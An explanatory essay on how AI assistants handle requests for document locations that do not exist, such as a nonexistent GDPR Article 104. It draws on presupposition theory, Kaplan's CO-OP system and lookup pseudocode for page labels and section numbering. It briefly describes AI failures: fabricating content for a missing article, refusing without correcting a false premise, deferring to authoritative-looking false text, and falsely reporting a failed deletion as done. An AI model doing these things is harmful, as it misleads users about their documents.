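# Training AI models to correct requests for pages, sections and lines that do not exist

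## What a request for a missing page takes for granted

People who work with long documents usually ask about them by location, such as page 12, section 4 or line 240. They now put many of these questions to AI assistants, and sometimes the location does not exist. For example, a user might ask, "What does Article 104 of the GDPR say about breach notification?" The GDPR, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), is the main European law on personal data and has 99 articles. The user very likely wants Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. It requires organisations to report a data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

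The part of a request that points to a place in a document is its locator, here "Article 104". An assistant can respond to a false locator in several ways. It can write a plausible paragraph about data breaches and attribute it to Article 104. This is fabrication, which means presenting content as coming from a place that does not exist or does not contain it. It can decline to answer, with or without a reason, which is abstention. Or it can give a corrective reply, in which it says that the assumption is false, explains what the document actually contains and helps with what the user probably meant. Here, it would tell the user that the GDPR ends at Article 99 and that the breach rules are in Article 33.

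To correct such requests reliably, a model needs both training and access to the documents, since it cannot correct a page count it has no way of knowing. But the difficulty starts with the question, because a user who asks about Article 104 assumes that it exists without saying so.

### An assumption that survives denial

Philosophers and linguists call what a question takes for granted its presupposition. The usual test is whether the assumption remains when a sentence is negated. "Page 12 mentions fees" and "page 12 does not mention fees" contradict each other, yet both assume that page 12 exists, as does the question "Does page 12 mention fees?" Ordinary implications usually don't survive negation. "Page 12 sets a fee of €50" implies that page 12 mentions money, but "page 12 does not set a fee of €50" does not.

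The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) treats this survival as the hallmark of presupposition, and counts names and definite descriptions ("the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago") among the many expressions that trigger it. "Article 104" works like a name. The entry also explains that a speaker can withdraw a presupposition when denying something but not when affirming it. "Page 12 does not mention fees, because there is no page 12" makes sense, whereas "Page 12 mentions fees, but there is no page 12" is a contradiction. An assistant that summarises Article 104 and then adds a note that the GDPR has only 99 articles therefore contradicts itself, even if the note is honest.

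Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "the king of France is bald" is false, because part of its meaning is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in "On Referring" (1950) that the sentence is neither true nor false. Cohen (2008) explains the reasoning in course notes on the dispute. A sentence of this kind first picks something out and then attributes a property to it. If it picks out nothing, it attributes nothing, and there is nothing to call true or false. The same reasoning applies to "Article 104 requires notification within 72 hours". The 72-hour deadline is correct, but there is no Article 104 to require it, so anyone who grades the answer by its deadline alone will miss the fault.

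According to the encyclopedia, Strawson softened his view in 1964, allowing that people may naturally call "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" false if the town has no swimming pool. The sentence is about Jones, and the pool is incidental. The same distinction applies to locators. "Article 104 is badly drafted" is about Article 104, so it has no subject if the article does not exist, while "the GDPR deals with breaches in Article 104" is about breaches and only gets the location wrong. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* uses its title phrase for cases where a false presupposition does not stop a sentence from making its main point. The running request is close to these cases. Without the article number, it is still a clear question about breach notification, whereas "Summarise Article 104" would leave an assistant with almost nothing to go on.

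### Why playing along confirms the mistake

Strawson treated presupposition as a relation between sentences. Robert Stalnaker argued in papers of the 1970s that the facts to explain concern what speakers take for granted. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) describes presupposing as treating something, sincerely or not, as background that the participants share. In the simplest version, this common ground is common belief, meaning that everyone believes the thing, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. On this account, the user who asks about Article 104 has a mistaken belief about the regulation and assumes that the assistant shares it.

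People add things to the common ground all the time without stating them, mostly without harm. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may never have heard that she has a sister, but he will normally just accept it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this adjustment accommodation. His rule is roughly that if someone says something that needs a presupposition not yet in place, then within limits the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, "provided that nobody objects". The conversational score tends to change so that what was said counts as correct. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has played incorrectly, and the walk does not create a fourth ball.

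Accommodation makes it easy to see why a straight answer about Article 104 feels cooperative. It also shows what is wrong with one. Alice knows whether she has a sister, and Bob has no reason to doubt her. The encyclopedia notes that accommodation works only where the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. A user has no such authority over the number of articles in the GDPR. In this respect the regulation is like baseball, and no amount of asking will give it a 104th article. (Lewis's rule is about conversation between people. It is no evidence about why a language model goes along with a mistake.)

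In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), S. Jerrold Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew the practical conclusion for programs that answer English questions from a database. He imagined a user asking a typical program which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The program returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course, how many people passed, and whether the course was given that spring, and the program answers "no", "zero" and "no". Each answer is accurate, but the user needed four questions to discover that there had been no course. Kaplan called this stonewalling. He argued that a respondent who detects a false assumption and lets it stand has implicitly confirmed it. The cooperative answer, which he called a "corrective indirect response", negates the assumption.

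An assistant can mislead a user without fabricating anything. Suppose the user asks, "Does Article 104 require notice within 72 hours?" when there is no Article 104, and the assistant replies "No". Russell would count that answer as true. By Kaplan's standard it is still a bad answer, because the user goes on believing that Article 104 exists and contains some other rule.

Kaplan also built a working system, CO-OP, whose method carries over well to requests for missing pages. CO-OP broke a question into the sets of things it mentioned and the links between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" involves students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the database returned an answer, CO-OP gave it without further checking. If the result was empty, CO-OP ran each connected part of the question as a separate query and reported the smallest part that came back empty, with a reply such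 as "I don't know of any linguistics courses." Sometimes every part returned results but the full question did not. When a user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods, CO-OP said it found nothing and offered a list of what NASA Headquarters sponsored in any field.

The same procedure applies to the Article 104 request. The GDPR exists, but it has no Article 104. The article number is the smallest part of the request that fails, so the reply should say that this article does not exist. Replying that nothing was found about breaches would identify the wrong part as missing. A request about the 72-hour deadline in Article 34 would need a different correction, because the article and the deadline both exist but the deadline is not in that article.

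CO-OP had an easier job because its facts were already in a structured database and each check was one more ordinary query. Its replies also went beyond denial where possible. A corrective reply both denies a presupposition of the question and serves the larger goal behind it. Hobbs and Robinson (1979), in *Why Ask?*, found indirect answers that do each of these in dialogues between people working on a task.

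### The ways a locator can be wrong

The error in "Article 104" is the simplest kind, because the document has fewer than 104 articles. Other locators fail for other reasons, and the reason affects how a model should check the locator and correct the request.

| Kind | Example | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the end | Article 104 of the GDPR | Articles 1 to 99 |
| Gap or repealed provision | Clause 8 of a lease | Clauses 1 to 7 and 9 to 20, because the parties struck out clause 8 and kept the other numbers |
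| Unit the document does not have | Article 16(2) of the GDPR | A single unnumbered paragraph in Article 16 |
| Wrong pairing | The 72-hour deadline in Article 34 of the GDPR | Article 34, on telling the affected people about a breach; the 72 hours are in Article 33 |
| Another edition | Article 88a of the GDPR | No such article in the law in force; a proposed amendment would add one |

A missing location is a locator that matches no place in the document. Every row of the table shows one except the wrong pairing, where the place exists but does not contain what the request says it does.

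A lease can have a clause 20 but no clause 8, so comparing the requested number with the highest one in the document won't catch every missing clause. Drafters often leave these gaps on purpose, because renumbering would break cross-references to the later clauses. Sometimes the number stays on the page with "repealed" or "intentionally omitted" beside it. The accurate correction is then that the provision has been removed, which is more informative than "there is no clause 8".

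The same number can belong to several series in one document. The GDPR opens with 173 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law. Recital 104 concerns transfers of data to countries outside the Union, but there is no Article 104. Whether "104" is a mistake therefore depends on the unit named in the request.

Different editions make correction harder, because the user may be looking at the very passage they cite. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 33 GDPR Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner* reproduces the British version, which has the same article number and deadline as the EU text but requires the organisation to notify the Commissioner instead of the supervisory authority. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a proposal, now under negotiation in Brussels, to extend the deadline in Article 33 from 72 to 96 hours. The Council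 of the EU announced its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. Until those negotiations produce a new law, "the 96-hour deadline in Article 33" is wrong for the regulation in force but correct for the proposal. An assistant that flatly calls it a mistake may be correcting someone who was reading the proposal.

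### What a lookup can settle, and what it cannot

Real questions often rest on false assumptions, and most of these are harder to check than whether a page exists. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found them in a quarter of the questions they studied from an online forum, and called the validity of a presupposition "inherently debatable". One of their examples is a question about why the equal and opposite reaction in Newton's law does not cancel every action. A reader has to know physics to find the error, and has to interpret the question to be sure that the asker made it. Checking whether the GDPR has an Article 104 takes no such interpretation, and a reader can usually do it by looking in the document. If a request pairs a real place with content that isn't there, checking it takes more work, because someone has to read that place and perhaps search the rest of the text for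 the content, but the evidence is still all in one document.

This holds only if the assistant has the document. Suppose a user asks about page 12 of a lease but forgets to attach it, or the software passes on only the first eight pages. The page reference may be correct, but the assistant cannot check it, so the honest reply is to say so and ask for the file or the missing part. If the assistant says that page 12 does not exist when it does, it is correcting a user who was right. A user with the paper copy will see the error at once and have less reason to believe the next correction.

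A false premise also differs from a missing answer. "Which lawyer drafted clause 7 of my lease?" assumes that the lease has a clause 7 and that a lawyer drafted it. Both may be true even if the lease doesn't name the lawyer. In that case there is nothing to correct, and "the lease does not give the name" is a complete reply. But replying "The GDPR does not provide that information" to the question about Article 104 doesn't correct the user's belief that the article exists, and it sends the user away from a document that has the answer in Article 33.

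When a request pairs a real article with content that isn't in it, the phrasing determines whether the request assumes something false. "What does Article 34 say about the 72-hour deadline?" assumes that the deadline is there. "Does Article 34 set a deadline in hours?" assumes only that Article 34 exists, so "no" is enough to answer it, though a helpful assistant would also point to Article 33.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, separate questions that break a formal rule, such as a division by zero, from questions whose answer the supplied passage lacks and from questions that assume a false fact. They warn against merging these groups, because their questions are unanswerable for different reasons. A request for a missing location does not fit neatly into one group. It assumes a false fact, but a lookup can show that the location is missing about as firmly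 as arithmetic rules out dividing by zero. Du and Hu did not test such requests, so their results do not show which group models treat most like a request for page 12 of an 11-page file.

Many assistants never handle a whole document at once. A retrieval-grounded system is an assistant that searches a collection for passages relevant to a question, a step called retrieval, and answers from what it finds. To make the search possible, software first cuts each document into chunks, short stretches of text of perhaps a few paragraphs. For the running request, the search will probably return chunks from Articles 33 and 34, because those are about breaches. The chunks won't show that the regulation stops at Article 99 unless one happens to include the end of the text and the model draws that conclusion. Otherwise, the model can't tell from the chunks whether an article doesn't exist or the search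 didn't return it.

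## Deciding what the assistant should reply

If the assistant has the full text of the GDPR and has identified Article 99 as the last article, it still has to decide how to answer a user who asks about breach notification in Article 104. It could invent an article, answer from Article 33 without mentioning the error, refuse, ask which article the user meant, or correct the number and then answer. Correcting and then answering is the best default, mainly because it adds only one sentence to the reply. But each alternative suits some similar request, and a model trained to give only one kind of reply will get those requests wrong.

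### Comparing the replies

Inventing an article is fine when the user wants an invented one. A lecturer might ask for a mock Article 104 to use in an exam, and nobody would be deceived. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behavior, allows this, giving the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article. Ordinarily, though, the user wants the real text, and if they copy the invented paragraph into a compliance memo, they will be citing a provision that nobody can find, even if the deadline in it is correct.

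Answering from Article 33 without mentioning the wrong number is much better, and it is probably what a busy colleague would do. The user gets the right rule quickly, and an attentive user may notice the discrepancy if the reply names Article 33. Other users won't notice, and will go on citing Article 104. The assistant is also guessing what the user meant without saying so. If the user was thinking of a different law, nothing in the reply warns them that the assistant has answered another question.

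OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by default, and counts deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". Whether the article number is material depends on the user. Someone who only wants to know the deadline doesn't need the number, but someone drafting a letter to the regulator may need it more than the deadline. The assistant usually can't tell which user it has, so it should mention the number.

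That wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the document. An update of 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's general approach. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult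 cases.

Scores that count only false claims do not penalize refusals, because a refusal contains nothing false. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating legal AI, argue that such scores miss a real failure. They ask whether each important legal claim has a warrant, which roughly means that the authority behind the claim exists, applies in the right place and on the right date, has the legal status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. They separately ask whether the system responded in the right way. It can answer, narrow the answer, ask for facts, warn, abstain or correct a false premise, and a good response may combine several of these.

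One of their six test prompts asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when in fact she joined the majority. The sample refusal declines to discuss Supreme Court opinions without a case citation. It passes all the checks on its sources and claims, and fails only on the choice of response, because it "misses the required false-premise correction". The sample that passes everything tells the user that the premise is wrong, that Ginsburg joined the majority, and which four justices dissented. The correction didn't require their names, but the user presumably wanted to know about the dissents, just as the user asking about Article 104 wants to know about breaches.

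Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 sample outputs by hand, three for each prompt, and tested no model. Their exercise shows that a grader can separate a refusal from a correction, but it can't show how often real systems refuse or whether users are better off with the correction. Another prompt is a useful check that an assistant that has learned to look for false premises can still accept a true one. In it, a user who lost a federal civil case against a private company asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Ordinarily they do, so a plain "yes" with the right rule passes, and a refusal again fails.

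The paper also warns anyone who checks citations automatically that a document can exist without containing the provision cited from it. A check that only confirms that the GDPR exists would pass an answer that cites its nonexistent Article 104.

A user who asks for a nonexistent Article 104 probably can't answer "Which article did you mean?", because they would have used the right number if they knew it. The question also leaves it unclear whether Article 104 exists. OpenAI advises its models to state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question. In its example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, and the good reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester.

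The assistant should ask a question when its answer depends on the user's reply. *Alignment, Control, and Agent Security* (2026) summarises InsufficiencyBench, a test in which attorneys removed material facts from 58 legal queries. Ten models mostly answered without flagging the gaps. For example, a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor is generally void in California, but a Texas court can rewrite and enforce it. A model that assumes one state without saying so can describe that state's law accurately and still mislead the user. GPT-5.2 caught more of the gaps than other models but often raised false alarms. The question about breach notification has no such gap, but "Summarise Article 104" does, so the assistant should correct the number and then ask what the user was looking for.

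### A model reply, part by part

A good reply to the GDPR request could read:

> The GDPR has no Article 104; it ends at Article 99. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If you meant telling the people affected, those rules are in Article 34.

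The reply should begin by denying only the part of the request that is wrong, in line with Kaplan's account of corrective answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz also want the system to explain the false premise before it answers any narrower question. Some users stop reading once they have the answer they wanted, so they would miss a correction that came after it.

Telling the user that the law ends at Article 99 lets them check the correction instead of taking the assistant's word that the article is missing. It may also help them find the source of the mistake. If the page in front of them is headed "Article 104", they have good reason to suspect that they are reading a different law.

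The second sentence gives the right locator, which the user needs to cite the rule or read it in full. The third answers the question. Many corrective replies could stop after the second sentence and still be honest, but the user would then have to ask again, even though the assistant already has the text.

The sentence about Article 34 is optional. "Breach notification" most naturally means telling the authority, but organisations sometimes also have to tell the people whose data leaked, and a few words are enough to cover that reading. The reply contains no apology and no speculation about how the user came to ask for Article 104, because neither would help.

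### Slips that are not worth a correction

There is a reasonable case against correcting every wrong reference. A user who gets a reference slightly wrong, when the intended passage is obvious, wants an answer and not a remark about numbering. OpenAI asks its models to correct factual inaccuracies gently and never to become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". It also warns that requiring confirmation for trivial actions can get users into the habit of approving everything. Similarly, if most corrections don't matter, users could plausibly learn to skip them all, including the one about Article 104. Some corrections will also be mistaken, which is worse than leaving a harmless slip alone.

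This is mostly a reason to avoid announcing the correction separately. Often the assistant can put the right locator in the answer itself. Suppose a user asks what Article 16(2) of the GDPR gives them. Article 16 has no numbered paragraphs, but the assistant can correct the citation without explaining that by replying, "The second sentence of Article 16 gives you the right to have incomplete personal data completed."

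A separate correction is worth making when the user is likely to reuse the wrong locator or when there is real doubt about which passage they meant. A user who asks about Article 104 is very likely to reuse the number, because people cite article numbers to each other.

The assistant should reply differently when software will read its output. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks for type annotations on some code and wants only the modified code back. OpenAI says the model should leave a bug in place without comment, though in a chat it should point the bug out. Similarly, a program that requests the text of clause 8 can't use a sentence explaining that the clause doesn't exist. But an empty string would make a missing clause look like a blank one, so the developer should define a separate value that means "no such clause".

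### Matching the reply to what the assistant knows

In the cases so far, the assistant had enough information to establish with certainty that the location was missing. Often it has less information, or different information, and its reply has to change.

| What the assistant knows | Example | What to reply |
|---|---|---|
| The location is missing | Article 104 of the GDPR | Deny that it exists, say where the document ends, and answer from the likely place; if there is no likely place, ask |
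| The location is real but the pairing is wrong | The 72-hour deadline in Article 34 of the GDPR | Say that Article 34 sets no such deadline and that the deadline is in Article 33 |
| The number fits two numbering schemes | "Page 12" of a report whose printed page 12 is the 14th page of the file | Let the rest of the request decide, and identify the page by both numbers; if nothing decides it, ask |
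| The assistant cannot check | Page 12 of a lease when only the first eight pages arrived | Say which pages arrived and ask for the rest, without denying that page 12 exists |

When a user asks about content that isn't at the location they cite, the assistant has to word its correction more carefully than when the location doesn't exist. If it has read only Article 34 of the GDPR, it can say that the deadline the user asked about is not in that article, but not that the GDPR has no such deadline. When a document has two numbering schemes, the assistant can usually tell which location the user means from the content they mention. If the user asks about "the fee table on page 12" and only one of the two pages that could be page 12 has a fee table, the assistant doesn't need to ask which page they mean.

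One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the incomplete lease. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the good reply, the assistant says the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations, "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. The equivalents for the lease would be a bare refusal and a reply that invents the contents of page 12.

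OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. A user who pasted a whole lease an hour ago will reasonably assume that the assistant still has all of it. If the assistant can now see only the first six clauses, it could reply, "I can only see clauses 1 to 6 now; could you paste clause 9 again?" This is accurate and tells the user what went wrong.

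Sometimes an assistant knows a document only from its training. A capable model can state that the GDPR has no Article 104, because that law is so widely discussed, but if asked about a town's parking rules it should say that it doesn't have the text. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, hedging about the GDPR is a small fault, and confidently denying a parking rule that exists is the worst outcome.

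### Requests that are partly valid

If a user asks for a summary of sections 1 to 9 of a seven-section report, the assistant can still do most of what they asked. When a model can't carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions. Here the assistant should open with "The report has seven sections" and summarise all seven. Refusing would deprive the user of seven useful summaries. The assistant should mention the number of sections even though the user probably just meant the whole report, because they may have a longer version and need to know that the assistant didn't receive two of its sections. Testers should watch for replies that contain nine summaries. A model can produce one without inventing any facts, by splitting section 7 into three, but it will give the user a false picture of the report.

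Sometimes the valid part of a request is useless by itself. If a report has seven sections and the user asks the assistant to compare section 3 with section 9, summarising section 3 doesn't give them a comparison. The assistant should instead say that the report ends at section 7 and ask which section they meant, perhaps suggesting one that covers the same subject as section 3. If the user asks for "the last two sections, 8 and 9", the assistant can summarise sections 6 and 7, which are the last two, and mention that the numbers were wrong.

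### When a wrong guess does damage

An instruction to delete line 240 of a 200-line file refers to something that doesn't exist, like the question about Article 104, but here the assistant should not act on its best guess. The user could have meant line 140, the last line, or a line in another file. A wrong guess about the GDPR wastes a minute of someone's time, while a wrong deletion can break a program without anyone noticing for weeks. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards asking first when the user may have mistyped or misremembered something and the action could have serious consequences.

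If a user asks the assistant to delete line 240 of a 200-line file, the assistant should ask a question that is easy to answer. It could reply, "The file has 200 lines, so I haven't deleted anything. Line 140 is a leftover debugging statement. Is that the one?" The user then knows that the file is unchanged and can answer in one word. The assistant should also check whether the file used to be longer. If the assistant removed 50 lines earlier in the session, the user may be reading line numbers from the old version, and the assistant can look up what line 240 was.

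Tools do not always catch the mistake. When told to delete line 240 of a 200-line file, the command-line editor sed changes nothing and reports no error. An assistant that assumes no error means success will tell the user that the line is gone. Ranges are riskier. When told to delete lines 190 to 240 from a list of 200 lines, Python removes the last eleven and reports no error. Doing the valid part was right for the summary, but here the assistant should ask before deleting anything, because if the end number is wrong, the start number may be wrong too.

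### A user who insists

Suppose the assistant says that a contract has 11 pages and the user replies, "No, page 12 is there, I'm looking at it." If the contract is the user's own, this is good evidence that the page exists. They may have a longer version, or the upload may have lost a page. The assistant should check the file again and, without making any claim about what page 12 contains, reply with something like, "The file I received has 11 pages and ends with the signatures. Your copy may be longer. If you send page 12, I can work from that."

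A user's insistence is weaker evidence with the GDPR, because the official text is public and the user's copy can't change it. The user may still be looking at a recital, a proposed amendment or another law, so it makes sense to ask once what heading is on the page. After that, the assistant should keep its position and stop arguing. OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance on a factual question just to agree with the user. In its example, a user rejects a gentle correction and repeats that the Earth is flat. The recommended reply is a single sentence saying that this contradicts the scientific consensus and that the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone. The assistant can still help the user who insists on Article 104 by explaining breach notification from Article 33.

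Correcting the user gets harder if they paste in a paragraph headed "Article 104". In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal passages with altered dates, scope or relationships between provisions, and a prompt that allowed them to discount misleading material. The models tended to trust false information that looked authoritative, and the larger ones were more prone to it. The test used multiple-choice questions, with no user insisting on anything, so it is only weak evidence that models will find it hard to reject pasted text. The assistant can summarise the paragraph, as long as it describes it as text the user supplied and says that the GDPR contains no such article.

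## Checking whether the place exists in the document

Before an assistant tells a user that the GDPR has no Article 104, it has to check whether that article exists. Language models can lose track of positions in a long text, so counting with ordinary code is safer. The code needs a location index, a list of the places in one version of a document with their numbers and positions in the file. An index of the GDPR would list its 99 articles and 173 recitals separately and record where each one starts.

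### The lookup

The code extracts the locator from the request, identifies the document and version, converts the number to a standard form and looks it up. It returns "present", "absent", "ambiguous" or "unknown".

```
check(request, files):
    locator = extract_locator(request)
    version = identify_version(request, files)
    if no version found:  return UNKNOWN

    unit, number = normalise(locator)
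    index  = location_index(version)
    places = index.find(unit, number)

    if one place:         return PRESENT, place
    if several places:    return AMBIGUOUS, places
    if index.is_complete(unit) and no heading in the text matches:
                          return ABSENT, index.last(unit)
    return UNKNOWN
```

The code finds no entry for Article 104. The list of articles is complete and no heading matches, so the code returns "absent" together with Article 99, which the assistant needs for its reply. The last line of the pseudocode, which is easy to leave out, returns "unknown" when the code finds nothing and can't show that its list is complete. If it returned "absent" instead, the assistant would tell users that a location is missing when it is there.

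A lookup result of "present" means only that the place exists. When a request pairs a real place with content that isn't there, such as the 72-hour deadline in Article 34, the lookup still returns "present", so the assistant has to read the article to catch the error.

A simple text pattern can extract most locators, because people write "Article 104" or "page 12". But some phrases only look like locators, such as "Chapter 11" in "Would this contract survive a Chapter 11 filing?", which refers to a kind of American bankruptcy. A crude pattern would treat it as a locator, and the assistant would reply that the contract has no chapter 11. A small model that recognises types of phrase can help. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, used one called GLiNER to find page numbers, dates, names and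 other items in questions about documents. They accepted most items at a confidence of 0.75 but required 0.8 for words that name parts of a document, and chose these thresholds by checking the output by hand.

The document is usually the file the user attached. If several versions fit the request, the code can check each one. When the results agree, it doesn't matter which version the user has. When they differ, the result is "ambiguous", and the assistant should say which version contains the place.

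The number then needs a standard form, because the same place can appear in a request in many ways.

| As the user writes it | Standard form | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 6(1)(f) | Article 6, paragraph 1, point f | Looking up only Article 6 and reporting that the whole locator exists |
| § 4.2 | Section 4, subsection 2 | Treating 4.2 as a decimal, which makes 4.1 and 4.10 the same section |
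| p. xii | Page xii, in Roman numerals | Converting it to 12, which is a different page in most books |

When a locator has several levels, the code should check them one at a time and report the first that fails, much as Kaplan's CO-OP reported the smallest part of a question that returned no results. For Article 16(2) of the GDPR, it would report that Article 16 exists but has no numbered paragraphs. The name of a unit can also mean different things in different languages. Germans read "§ 4" aloud as "Paragraph 4", so a German user who asks in English about paragraph 4 of a statute may well mean section 4.

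### Why one page can have three numbers

*PDF-UX* (Wyatt, 2024) explains that a page in a PDF can have three different numbers. Software uses the page index, which starts at 0, while people use the page number, which starts at 1. The author can also add a page label, such as "iv" or "A-8", for the viewer to display. The international standard for PDF, ISO 32000-2:2020, defines these labels in section 12.4.2. Ideally the label matches the number printed on the page, but this is not enforced.

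Page labels exist because many documents begin with a preface or contents list whose pages are numbered in Roman numerals. *Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, accessibility advice from the web standards body W3C, notes that the page numbered 1 may be the fifth or sixth in the document. A PDF stores its labels as ranges, each with a starting index, a numbering style and, if needed, a prefix and a first number.

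| Range starts at index | Style | Labels | Pages of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowercase Roman | i to iv | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | Arabic | 1 to 3 | 5 to 7 |
| 7 | Arabic, prefix "A-", first number 8 | A-8, A-9 and so on | 8 onwards |

If a range starts at index *k* and its first number is *s*, the page with number *n* in that range has index *k* + *n* − *s*. Adding 1 gives its place in the file. So the page labelled 2 has index 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 and is the sixth page. The code also has to check that the result falls before the next range starts. Otherwise it would find a "page 4" at index 7, where the file has page A-8.

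In a file with a long preface, a page's label can differ greatly from its position. pdfnaut's *Working with Page Labels*, documentation for a programming library, gives the example of a file whose label ranges start at indices 0 and 15. If the second range is the main text, numbered from 1, its page 12 is the 27th page of the file. A user who asks for page 12 could mean that page or the 12th page of the file, which is in the front matter, so the lookup should return both.

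Many files have no labels even though their authors numbered the pages. Wyatt tried five popular programs that convert Word documents to PDF, along with LibreOffice and Apple Pages, and all of them dropped the labels. Viewers then display each page's position in the file, regardless of its printed number. Even when a file has labels, two people can see different page numbers because some viewers don't support labels. The problem is familiar enough that the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit requires the page number a reader types into the viewer to match the one displayed in the filing.

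When a file has no labels, the code can look for printed numbers in the headers and footers. A number that appears in the same spot on each page and rises by one each time is almost certainly the page number. The index should store this number with the page's position in the file and any label, since the user could be quoting any of them.

Page numbers are harder to check in Word files and web pages, because these have no fixed page breaks. A Word document can be 11 pages long on one computer and 12 on another with different fonts. If a user asks about page 12 of such a file, the lookup should return "unknown" unless it has a PDF of what the user sees.

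### Sections, paragraphs and lines

For sections, articles and clauses, the index has to list every number, because some numbers below the highest may be missing. It should store the numbers as text, because lawmakers who insert an article between 88 and 89 often call it 88a, which a program that expects whole numbers may read as 88. A repealed provision needs its own entry, marked as repealed.

Numbering can also restart within a document. A contract with three schedules may have a clause 1 in the main text and another in each schedule, so the index needs the full path, such as "Schedule 2, clause 1". If a user writes only "clause 1", they probably mean the main text, but the code should return all four clauses and let the assistant decide which one the user means.

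The numbering in some files doesn't start at 1. The supplement to *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper submitted to the computer vision conference CVPR, opens with section 7 because sections 1 to 6 are in the main paper. If a user asks about section 3 of the supplement, a reply that says only that the section is missing would not help someone who has opened the wrong file.

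Paragraphs are easy to count when they have printed numbers, as in court judgments. Otherwise there is no agreed way to count them. Readers differ on whether a heading or list item is a paragraph, and on whether a paragraph continued from the previous page counts as the first on this one. Converting a document to text also adds errors. On a page with two columns, software that reads straight across will join parts of sentences from unrelated paragraphs.

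The code can count in several reasonable ways and compare the results. If a user asks for the third paragraph on a page and every method gives the same text, the result is "present". If the methods give different texts, the result is "ambiguous", and the assistant can quote the first few words of the text it chose. The result should be "absent" only if the number is too high for every method, such as paragraph 40 on a page with ten lines.

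Line numbers are reliable in program code, where newline characters separate lines, but counting tools can miss the last line. The Unix command `wc -l` counts newline characters, so it reports 199 for a 200-line program whose last line doesn't end with one. An index that relied on this count would leave out line 200.

In ordinary prose, line breaks depend on page width and type size, so line 30 on a laptop may be line 45 on a phone. Converting the file can move every break. If only converted text is available, the lookup can't determine which line the user sees and should return "unknown". Printed line numbers solve this if they survive the conversion. The CVPR supplement has them, and they continue from the main paper, so the heading of section 7 is at line 887. A user who asks about line 890 means a line near the top of the supplement's first page. Code that counts from the start of the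 file would return a different line, or none.

Tables and figures usually have numbered captions, which the index can list like headings. If the captions are unreadable, software can look for the tables themselves in an image of the page. Napolitano and colleagues set their detector to accept any detection with at least 10% confidence, and when two boxes mostly overlapped, they kept only the larger one. A low threshold makes sense for an index too, because a spurious table is easy to discard later, while a missed one can lead the model to say that a real table doesn't exist. However, detection can't show which table the author called Table 3.

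### Documents without headings

Many documents, such as letters and scanned reports, have no headings. In *Zero-Shot Document Understanding using Pseudo Table of Contents-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2025) present DocsRay, a system that uses a language model to create a table of contents for such documents. The model first finds the points where the subject changes. DocsRay then merges short segments into sections based on their topic and length, and the model writes a title for each section from sample passages. The system doesn't need headings or font sizes, and the model needs no extra training.

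The method seems useful for finding information. On MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents, the largest version of DocsRay answered 64.7% correctly, compared with 49.7% for GPT-4.1 and 65.8% for a human expert. But DocsRay also searches the document in two stages and rewrites the question, so we can't tell from these scores how much the invented sections contributed. The scores also don't measure whether the section boundaries are where a reader would put them.

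Sections that a model generates are not in the document. If the model divides a letter into six parts, the letter still has no section 4. The index should therefore mark these sections as generated, and the code should never use them to return "present" or "absent". The assistant can use them to help the user find a passage: "The letter has no numbered sections. The part about late fees is on page 3."

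DocsRay lists the sections it used under the heading "References" at the end of its answer, so a user may see an invented title there and ask about it in the next message. In that case the user has made no mistake. The assistant should recognise the title as its own, find the passage and explain that the title isn't printed in the document.

### One paper in three files

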